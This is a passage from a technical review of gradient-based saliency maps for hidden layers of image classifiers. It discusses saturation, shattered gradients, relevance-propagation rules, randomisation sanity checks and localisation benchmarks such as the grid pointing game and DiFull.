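Heads A and B receive the same representation and produce the same output, but their maps rank the units in opposite orders. Both maps are correct, because the first unit contributes three times as much as the second to head A's output and a third as much to head B's. Each map describes the representation and the head together, and the activations (1, 1) give no reason to prefer either ranking. Heads can have different maps even when they assign identical probabilities, because adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax output.

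With $\min(1, h_1)$, the same saturated unit that Dhamdhere and colleagues describe, the map misrepresents the model itself. The unit's activation can fall from 2 to 1 without changing the output, and the whole drop in output comes as the activation falls from 1 to 0. Layer integrated gradients with a baseline of zero covers that range too, so it gives the unit its full credit of 1.

In the last row, the two units are redundant. Either is enough to keep the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this network to argue that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss this kind of redundancy. Researchers who check a gradient map by removing single units would find that the two methods agree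 perfectly here, and could wrongly conclude that neither unit matters. DeepLIFT, which the paper proposes, passes back differences from a reference input instead of derivatives. With a reference of (0, 0), it gives each unit 1/2, as does layer integrated gradients. These equal shares are reasonable, but they do not show that either unit alone would have been enough.

Both problems occur in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of photographs from black up to the original and measured the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the output levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The logits, which are the class scores before the softmax, also levelled off, as did the outputs of intermediate layers, so choosing a logit as the target does not avoid saturation.

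Veit and colleagues tested redundancy by deleting single blocks from a 110-layer residual network. Accuracy hardly changed, except when they deleted blocks that reduce the resolution. Error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks. In VGG, which has no skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. These experiments removed whole blocks rather than hidden units, but they make it likely that one-at-a-time tests underestimate importance in networks with skip connections.

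Saturation can also make a map depend on details that hardly affect the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) varied the saturation of hand-built recurrent networks whose workings were known in advance. Three of them differed by less than 0.001 in the factor that scaled an internal counter, yet their gradient-based heat maps were qualitatively different. Integrated gradients was much more resistant to saturation than multiplying the gradient by the input.

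### Noise and the number of layers crossed

Plain gradient maps often look grainy, with high scores scattered over unimportant regions. One explanation is that the gradient becomes more erratic with every layer it crosses. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

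Their main theorem applies directly to hidden layers. Take a unit separated from the output by $L$ layers, and compare its gradient for two typical inputs. In a plain network, the correlation between the two gradients is

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

ReLU gates make the gradients for different inputs less correlated with each layer they pass back through. For a typical pair of inputs, half of the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each additional layer therefore halves the share of one input's open paths that are also open for the other. The correlation between the two gradients is 0.5 after one layer and about 0.001 after ten.

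Skip connections slow this decay. With batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales the output of each block before the skip connection adds it to the input. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 0.1 when $\beta$ is 1. Balduzzi and colleagues gave convolutional networks 256 photographs and found that similarities between the gradients for different images quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks, but remained visible at 50 layers in networks with skip connections.

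These results on shattered gradients explain saliency maps only to a limited extent. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Two nearly identical images also share most of their open gates, so they are not the typical pair the theorem describes. Finally, the analysis concerns correlation between the gradients for different inputs, which is different from graininess within one map.

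Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Kim and colleagues traced the gradient backwards through Inception v4 and found that background scores were small at late layers but grew towards the input, which they attributed to repeated multiplication. But in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different depths and found that depth had little effect on the fine-grained detail in their maps. Batch normalisation increased this detail considerably, while skip connections made only a slight difference. They leave open how to reconcile this with the earlier finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise. Part of the answer may be that they measured detail within a map, after training, and that their standard networks had only three to five layers.

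The type of layer the gradient passes through may matter more than the number of layers. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the gradient at each layer of a ResNet50 and found that fine-grained detail increased sharply at every max-pooling layer. An untrained copy showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the architecture causes it, and the pattern changed clearly when they replaced max-pooling with average pooling. The noise in a hidden layer's map should therefore depend on whether any max-pooling lies between that layer and the output.

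Researchers disagree about whether the noise carries information. Kim and colleagues removed background activations from the hidden layers of a small classifier, and the predicted class stayed the same for most images. They also pasted one fixed random patch into the corner of every training image and found non-zero gradients there, although the patch could not help the network tell classes apart. This second result is weaker than it looks because the patch never varied, so training did not push the network to become insensitive to changes in it. The gradient may correctly show that such changes would affect the score.

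Muzellec and colleagues also treat the noise as an artefact. They used the gradient to predict how small changes to an image would affect the output, and filtering the finest detail out of the gradient barely increased the prediction error. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that the noise reflects sharp transitions in the function the network has learned, so smoothing a map makes it less faithful. When they trained a network with a smooth substitute for ReLU, their measure of fine detail in the plain gradient fell by about half. Both accounts can be true of the same network, with pooling adding one pattern and sharp transitions another. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the question as unsettled.

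### Influence through the backward pass and through training

Later layers affect the map both when it is computed, because the backward pass multiplies by their derivatives, and through training. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For a weight in an earlier layer, the chain rule makes the later layers' derivatives part of this derivative, so the earlier layers learn features that help the later layers reduce the loss.

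For example, suppose the two hidden units are $h_1 = u_1x$ and $h_2 = u_2x$, and that both weights and the input $x$ equal 1. To raise the output, a training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 times the gradient to the weights. The weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ become 1.3 and 1.1 under head A, and 1.1 and 1.3 under head B.

We can also explain the first hidden unit directly, by taking its derivative with respect to the input. This derivative is 1.3 if the network was trained with head A and 1.1 if it was trained with head B. The head is not part of this backward pass, so explaining a hidden unit directly removes the first route of influence, but the head still affects the result through the weights it helped shape during training. A probe trained on a frozen representation cannot have shaped that representation, though the original head did. In models that learn intermediate concepts and final answers together,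 both parts shape the earlier weights.

Training can change a map considerably even if the architecture and the rules of the backward pass stay the same. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ResNet50 classifiers trained on ordinary images with others trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the images. This adversarial training produces sparse maps instead of the noisy ones that result from ordinary training, and the paper explains the effect mathematically for two-layer networks. The comparison does not isolate the influence of later layers on earlier weights, since adversarial training changes all the layers at once.

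Training may also contribute to saturation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* proposes that gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well. If so, a low score could mean either that the network never used a feature or that it has learned to rely on it completely.

### Why a map of what the model uses must depend on later layers

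Dependence on the later layers is appropriate when a map is meant to show which hidden units the model uses for an answer, because those layers determine how the model uses them. A method that gave heads A and B the same map would be wrong about at least one of them. Sixt and colleagues make the same point about methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, arguing that a map ignoring the last layer cannot faithfully explain the prediction because that layer determines it.

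A gradient-based saliency map for a hidden layer describes how later layers use the representation, not the representation itself. For example, a hidden-layer map for "pneumonia" shows a radiologist which activations this classifier's head relies on for pneumonia. A different head given the same activations might rely on others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution scores have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that studies should report those assumptions. Studies that use hidden-layer maps should therefore report the head and the chosen output.

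This defence does not cover saturation and redundancy. When they produce zero gradients, the model still uses the units, and the map fails to show it. Although a high score on a plain gradient map means that small changes to the unit would affect the output, a score of zero means only that small changes would not. Removing the unit, or the unit and its backups, might still change the output.

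## Tests that randomise the later layers

If a hidden-layer map describes how the later layers use a representation, replacing those layers should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this expectation into a test for any saliency method, which overwrites a network's trained weights with random ones and measures how much the map changes.

### Randomising from the output downwards

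In cascading randomisation, the experimenter randomises the layer that produces the class scores and recomputes the map, then repeats this for each layer below in turn until no trained weights remain. The first few steps matter most for hidden-layer maps, because they change only the layers that use the hidden representation and leave the representation itself the same.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps using three measures. Spearman rank correlation, calculated once with signed scores and once with absolute values, measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern patch by patch. The third measure is the correlation between histograms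 of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges. Unrelated maps score close to zero on all three.

Plain gradient maps passed because they changed when the later layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM, the one method in the comparison that maps only a hidden layer, also passed. Its SSIM results are less reassuring, since on Inception its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation maps did.

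Gradient×input (the pixel version of gradient×activation) and integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signed correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the absolute values still correlated and the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random vectors instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the products.

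The same thing should happen with gradient×activation at a hidden layer. In the toy network, the second unit of the first hidden layer is inactive, so it scores 0 whatever the later weights are. Because inactive units keep their zero scores, the maps from before and after randomisation can look alike even when the sign and size of every other score have changed.

One of the original results was wrong because a bug in the code kept the guided backpropagation maps identical for early layers. Sixt and colleagues confirmed the bug and obtained different maps, so guided backpropagation does depend on the early weights. It still fails the test for later layers, because the maps stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised only the last layer of VGG-16.

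### The modified backward rules

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation differ from the plain gradient only in which values they pass back through a ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write all three as filters on the score that arrives from the layer above. If the toy network's output is three times the third unit of the second hidden layer, the scores arriving at the first hidden layer are −3, 12 and 27. The first and third units of the first hidden layer are active.

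| Rule | What passes back through the ReLU | Result in the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Any score, if the unit is active | (−3, 0, 27) |
| Deconvolution | Positive scores, active or not | (0, 12, 27) |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive scores of active units | (0, 0, 27) |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the output score, known as relevance, instead of derivatives. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If $h_j$ is the activation of an earlier unit and $w_{ij}$ its weight into a later unit $i$, the basic rule is

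$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}h_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}h_k}\,R_i$$

In networks made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, this gives the same map as gradient×input, so Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method. The z+ rule keeps only the positive contributions in both the numerator and the denominator. The αβ rule computes the positive and negative shares separately, then subtracts β times the negative shares from α times the positive shares, with α − β = 1. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the z+ rule.

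The toy network's output of 24 comes entirely from the third unit of the second hidden layer. That unit receives −1 from the first unit of the first hidden layer and 9 from the third, for a total input of 8. The basic rule gives the first hidden layer relevances of −3, 0 and 27. The z+ rule gives 0, 0 and 24, which leaves out the first unit's negative effect on the score. With α = 2 and β = 1, the relevances are −24, 0 and 48. All three sets add up to 24, so the total cannot be used to tell which is right. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need further rules for their attention layers.

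### Why relevance forgets the later layers

Sixt and colleagues attribute the failures of the z+ rule to the matrices it uses. Each layer's backward step multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. This turns any list of relevances into a positive mixture of the matrix's columns, so the result lies in the cone between those columns. Multiplying by the matrix of another layer gives new columns that are mixtures of the old ones, and the cone narrows.

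Suppose two classes start with relevances of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to one unit below and 40% to the other:

| Layers crossed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two maps are practically the same. In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one, which means that it can be written as $C = c\,\gamma^\top$ for two fixed lists of numbers $c$ and $\gamma$. For any relevance $v$ from the later layers,

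$$Cv = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The later layers affect only the number in brackets. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so this number visibly changes the map only when it is negative and reverses the map's sign.

Negative entries can prevent this collapse. If each layer's matrix were a rotation, for example, two relevance vectors that began at right angles would stay at right angles through any number of layers. But negative entries do not always prevent it, since Everett found that the gradient also loses directions in untrained networks without skip connections.

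The theorem describes an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit, and it excludes some limits, such as those with two columns at right angles. Real networks have a few dozen layers, so measurements on them are stronger evidence. Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of random relevance vectors backwards from the final layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 for 200 ImageNet images. At each layer they computed the pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, although the αβ rule converged less strongly in VGG-16 when α was 5. The z+ rule exceeded 0.999999 in a six-layer network.

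Another test compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, without changing the network. The SSIM between them was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

DeepLIFT separates positive and negative contributions but, unlike the z+ rule, lets each influence the other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the lack of mixing causes the convergence.

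For a hidden layer, the number of matrices between it and the output should matter a great deal. A z+ map of the last hidden layer in a ResNet crosses only one layer of class weights, so it can still differ between classes. The difference should fade at earlier layers. Some implementations keep the basic rule for the final fully connected layers and use αβ only for the convolutions. In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that this let the later layers brighten or darken whole areas of the map, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. A user who checks only whether the map changes could easily miss that the fine detail does not.

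### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

The matrix argument does not cover guided backpropagation, which is not a plain product of matrices because it applies a ReLU to the scores on the way back. Nie and colleagues give a different explanation, starting with a random-weight network that has one convolutional layer followed by one fully connected layer. With enough filters, this network's guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

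A filter responds to a patch of the image only if it points roughly the same way as the patch. If many random filters respond, their average points in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters with only positive weights, so each sum resembles its patch, and the patches together resemble the image. In a plain gradient, the weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters cancel and leave noise.

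The image is easy to recover when the filters cover small patches. Nie and colleagues estimate that keeping the error below 0.1 takes at most around a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Deconvolution also recovers the image, but only when the network has max-pooling.

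In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The first layer learns to detect edges, so patches without edges drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. To find out which layers were responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Once the convolutional layers had trained weights, the guided backpropagation maps looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. This changed the plain gradient considerably but hardly affected the guided backpropagation map.

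Users of hidden-layer maps can therefore make two opposite mistakes. They may attribute to the representation a pattern in a plain gradient map that comes from the head. With guided backpropagation or the z+ rule, they may think the map shows the reasons for a particular answer, when the layers that decide the answer have almost no effect on the map. For example, identical z+ maps from two heads on the same representation are no evidence that the heads rely on the same units. A quick check is to compute the map for a second class.

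### Does the choice of task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images used in the test could explain why guided backpropagation failed it. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A random network may therefore respond mainly to the digit, as a trained one should, so similar maps do not necessarily mean that the method ignores the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images are used to test it.

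Some experiments used tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. One set of images combined digits with added shapes, and separate networks were trained to classify the digit or the shape, each reaching 99% accuracy. Another task paired small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. In both cases, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained networks highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from those of random networks, and plain gradients did equally well.

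These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They don't show whether it depends on the later layers, because the trained and random networks differed in every layer. Early and middle layers that had learned to suppress the baboon would produce the same result, which would fit Nie and colleagues' finding that the trained convolutional layers do the filtering. Testing the later layers would require keeping the trained earlier layers and randomising only the head. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

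### Noise, and what randomisation leaves intact

Another objection is to using the test to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) compared it with an occlusion test, which covers the highest-scoring parts of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. They used three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, and replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. On the occlusion test, guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients, even though guided backpropagation did worse than those three on the randomisation test.

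One cause is noise. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by a term for shared pattern:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method outputs fresh random noise every time, the covariance and the SSIM are both about zero, so the method appears highly sensitive to the weights even though its maps contain no information. Plain gradients are noisy, so they also appear somewhat more sensitive than they are.

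Another cause is that top-down randomisation does not change the earlier layers. If these do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, and a faithful map must leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single unit. Suppose the unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, one group ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 3% chance of matching it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports a visible form of the effect, in which object shapes disappeared from its maps before edges did because the layers that detect edges were randomised last.

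Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores because most of the signal bypassed that layer. A faithful saliency map should barely change in that case.

These arguments explain moderate similarity after randomisation, but not the nearly identical maps that Sixt and colleagues obtained for different classes. That comparison used a trained network with no randomised layers, and noise would have lowered the similarity. Good occlusion scores also do not show that a method responds to the later layers. Most ImageNet photographs contain one kind of object, so a map that highlights the object for every class will usually cover the pixels that matter for the correct one. Binder and colleagues accept that randomising the weights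 should affect a map, but they recommend using the test only to detect an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Repaired versions and recent use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34. Efficient MPRT does not compare maps at all. It calculates how much the map's complexity, $\xi$, rises when every weight is random:

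$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The original map is $e$, the map of the random network is $\hat e$, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, reversing the original order. Random maps scored lower than in the original test, as they should, but a few real methods sometimes scored even lower.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test behaved when they disturbed the images or the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, all three versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74, and the repaired ones usually scored higher than the original. Neither repaired version isolates the influence of the later layers, which is a drawback for hidden-layer maps. Smooth MPRT randomises from the input upwards, and Efficient MPRT randomises all the layers at once.

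The choice of similarity measure remains a problem in recent work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, a new form of relevance propagation. The HOG similarity stayed at about 0.99 and the rank correlation at about 1.00, while SSIM fell to around 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps from an image classifier with built-in explanations kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation. But the patch-level rank correlation turned negative, and the overlap between the top tenths of the two maps fell to 0.109, about the level expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading because smooth maps with no negative values point in broadly similar directions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG but omits SSIM, citing the criticisms of Binder and colleagues.

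A better reference point for the similarity between trained and random models' maps would be the similarity between maps from two different random models. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds this comparison for integrated gradients in a weather-forecasting model. The trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to one another. This rules out the possibility that the architecture alone produces the trained model's map for a given input, which a single similarity score cannot do.

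### What a pass proves

Passing a randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the randomised weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, therefore overstates what the test shows by listing it as a measure of fidelity, or faithfulness. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the result as a heat map. It would pass because changing any weight would change the whole map, but its scores would be unrelated to how the network computes its answer.

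Grad-CAM passed the original test, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that it can highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the output. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the test necessary but not sufficient. A clear failure is more informative than a pass, because a map that does not depend on the head cannot explain the head's output.

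## Tests in image classifiers, layer by layer

Randomising the later layers can show that a map depends on them, but not that it marks the right places. Testing that requires cases where researchers know at least part of the right answer. Some groups have created such cases by combining photographs, and others by building networks that cannot use part of an image. Repeating these tests at several layers shows how much a map's quality depends on the layer it comes from.

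### Four photographs in a grid

Researchers usually compute plain gradients for the input pixels and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, so comparing the two methods also means comparing two layers. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated these effects by computing every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They began with two small networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. In the extended version, they concentrated on the deeper VGG19 and ResNet152 and checked the results on five other networks.

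Their basic test is the grid pointing game. It uses ImageNet photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, and places four of them, from different classes, in a 2×2 grid. The map for one of the four classes then gets the score

$$L = \frac{\text{positive scores in the cell of that class}}{\text{positive scores in the whole grid}}$$

A map that stays inside the correct cell scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25. Each method produced 2,000 maps, one for each of the four cells in 500 grids.

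A whole photograph is a fairer target than a box around the object, because classifiers also use backgrounds as evidence. But the network still processes the whole grid, so a photograph in another cell can affect the class score, as in the earlier example of two dog breeds in opposite corners. The grid game therefore measures localisation, and a low localisation score may mean either that the map is bad or that the network uses the other cells.

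### The same layer for every method

At the input, gradient×input and integrated gradients placed positive scores almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, they localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues conclude that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from the layer at which it was applied. The pattern held across all seven networks. Integrated gradients and gradient×activation improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near the last layer. At the input, Grad-CAM highlighted edges in all four cells, and its median score was below that of a uniform map.

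Some of the agreement between methods at the last layer follows from their formulas. As shown earlier, Grad-CAM and gradient×activation give the same positive map at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet such as ResNet152. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives this map. The methods' similar scores on VGG19 are stronger evidence, because that network has several layers after its convolutions and the methods could have differed.

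Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did not improve in the same way. With average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position of the last convolutional layer, so a plain gradient map is uniform and always scores 0.25. The gradient selects the channels that matter to the class, and the spatial pattern comes entirely from the activations. Good localisation at this layer is therefore evidence of where those channels are active, but only weak evidence that gradients can distinguish between positions.

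A map from the last convolutional layer explains only the few layers after it, and it is very coarse. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) points out that when a 7 by 7 map is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, interpolation produces 99.9% of the values. Its method still uses the last layer, but gets a finer map by running the network on several enlarged copies of the image and averaging the resulting activations and gradients.

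Rao and colleagues took the opposite approach and blurred the noisy map at the input. On VGG19, blurred integrated gradients at the input localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also made the two methods more likely to succeed and fail on the same images. The rank correlation between their localisation scores rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet152.

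Blurring gradient×input helped on VGG19 but hardly at all on ResNet152. It also failed on a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation, so batch normalisation is the likely cause. Rao and colleagues suggest that it scrambles the signs of individual contributions by centring activations around zero, so adding neighbouring scores no longer gives a meaningful result. Even on VGG19 the success is limited, because the widest blurring window was 257 pixels and each photograph was only 224 pixels wide. A map blurred that widely can identify the right photograph without showing which part of it mattered.

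Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored well at every depth when it used the z+ rule for most convolutional layers. To find out why, Rao and colleagues varied how much extra weight the backward pass gave to positive contributions. With little or no extra weight, localisation was poor, especially at the input. They argue that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs of the last layers' scores, where localisation is already good. If so, the good result at the input comes mostly from the last layers, and the map leaves out negative evidence that the earlier layers use. Sixt and colleagues likewise found that the z+ rule loses information during the backward pass.

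### Cells that cannot affect the output

Rao and colleagues designed a setting called DiFull ("fully disconnected") to remove the ambiguity of the grid game. The convolutional layers process each of the four photographs separately, and each photograph has its own copy of the classification head. The output of the top-left head cannot depend on the other three photographs, so any positive attribution to them is an error. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, which tests whether a method marks everything that resembles the class, even where it cannot affect the output.

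Grad-CAM failed this test. At the last layer, it marked both corners because it multiplies each channel by a single weight for the whole grid. If the class's channels are equally active in the two corners, the corners get equal scores and the localisation score cannot exceed 0.5. Layer-CAM avoided this problem because it keeps a separate gradient at each position.

Gradient×activation, integrated gradients and even the plain gradient were almost perfect at every layer, though enlarging the maps caused small losses. The test's design almost guarantees this result, because no path leads from the other cells to the chosen score, so the derivatives there are zero. Replacing every attribution score inside the correct cell with a random positive number would still give a perfect result. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient.

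In DiPart, a less artificial version of the test, each head pools only the positions above its own photograph, but the convolutions can still carry information across the borders. The results were similar, except that gradient methods also marked a thin strip of the neighbouring cells. The strip was wider for maps at earlier layers, as expected, since more convolutions lie between those layers and the output.

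LRP also passed DiFull, but Rao and colleagues showed that this result depends on how the network is implemented. They inserted a linear layer before the head with two extra units, one holding the sum of all activations from the disconnected cells and the other holding the negative of that sum. Both units feed the head with the same weight, so they cancel and the output is unchanged. The z+ rule, however, ignores the negative unit. If the positive unit contributes 99 and the connected cell contributes 1, then 99% of the relevance goes to photographs that cannot affect the output. Gradients are unaffected because the derivatives through the two units also cancel.

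Taimeskhanov and colleagues built the restriction into the masked classifier described earlier, so the bottom 54 rows of pixels in the image cannot influence any class score. The network still works as a classifier, correctly classifying 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked copy.

Half of the 200 test images join the top of one photograph to the bottom strip of another from the same class. The other half come from an image generator and show one animal stacked on another of the same kind. Each map is measured by the ratio of the L2 norm of its scores in the unseen strip to the L2 norm of the whole map. The strip covers 24% of the image, but a uniform map would have a ratio of 49%, because its L2 norm grows with the square root of the area.

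| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant that gives more weight to some positions when averaging) | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM (finds channel weights by optimisation) | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM (uses the main pattern in the activations, without a class) | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Grad-CAM does better than a uniform map, but its results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on the joined photographs. These figures are also too low as a measure of errors at the hidden layer, because the enlarged map places many of the ignored hidden rows above the unseen strip, where the measure does not count their scores as errors.

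The theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues mentioned earlier gives a lower bound for a network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, max-pooling and a single linear layer. When the weights are random with variance $\tau^2$ and the linear layer ignores the lower half of the image, the expected Grad-CAM score at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{GC}_{ij}] \ge \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|_2$$

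Here $h\times w$ is the size of the activation grid, $h'\times w'$ is its size after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the image under that position. The right-hand side does not depend on whether the linear layer can use the position, so a bright patch has the same bound in the ignored half as in the other half.

The expected Grad-CAM value is positive in an untrained network because of the method's final ReLU. Each channel weight is an average of random numbers centred on zero, so the weighted sum at a position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem covers only untrained networks, so the evidence against Grad-CAM in practice comes from the experiment with the trained classifier.

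### Pointing at objects from different depths

The pointing game is a simpler test that uses ordinary photographs. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the named object or within 15 pixels of it. Rebuffi and colleagues used it to test maps at different depths of ResNet50 and VGG16, with 4,952 photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. Always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.6%, because photographers tend to put objects there. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one other class in the picture, the same strategy scores 42.4%.

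On ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.3% at its best layer, the last convolutional one, and 82.3% on the harder subset. At most of the layers tested, it did worse than always pointing at the centre of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, so it can't separate a cat from a dog when the channels respond to both. Early channels are the least specific. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at each depth and found that it generally predicted the class less accurately at earlier layers. Methods that keep the gradient at each position can still separate the animals, because the gradient may differ between them.

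Maps from early layers are detailed, and maps from late layers are better at telling classes apart, so Rebuffi and colleagues tried combining them. They added or multiplied the maps, weighting the layers in four ways, such as by probe accuracy. The table gives hit rates for all the photographs.

| Method | ResNet50, best layer | ResNet50, best combination | VGG16, best layer | VGG16, best combination |
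|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×activation | 90.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 88.7% | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3% | 90.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Plain gradient | 83.9% | 83.3% | 86.6% | 82.7% |

Combining layers helped gradient×activation a little on the full set of photographs and more on the harder subset, where its hit rate on VGG16 rose from 74.5% to 77.4%. It lowered Grad-CAM's hit rate on VGG16 by six points, presumably because the poor early maps degraded the good late one. Combining maps can only help if they carry some information about the class.

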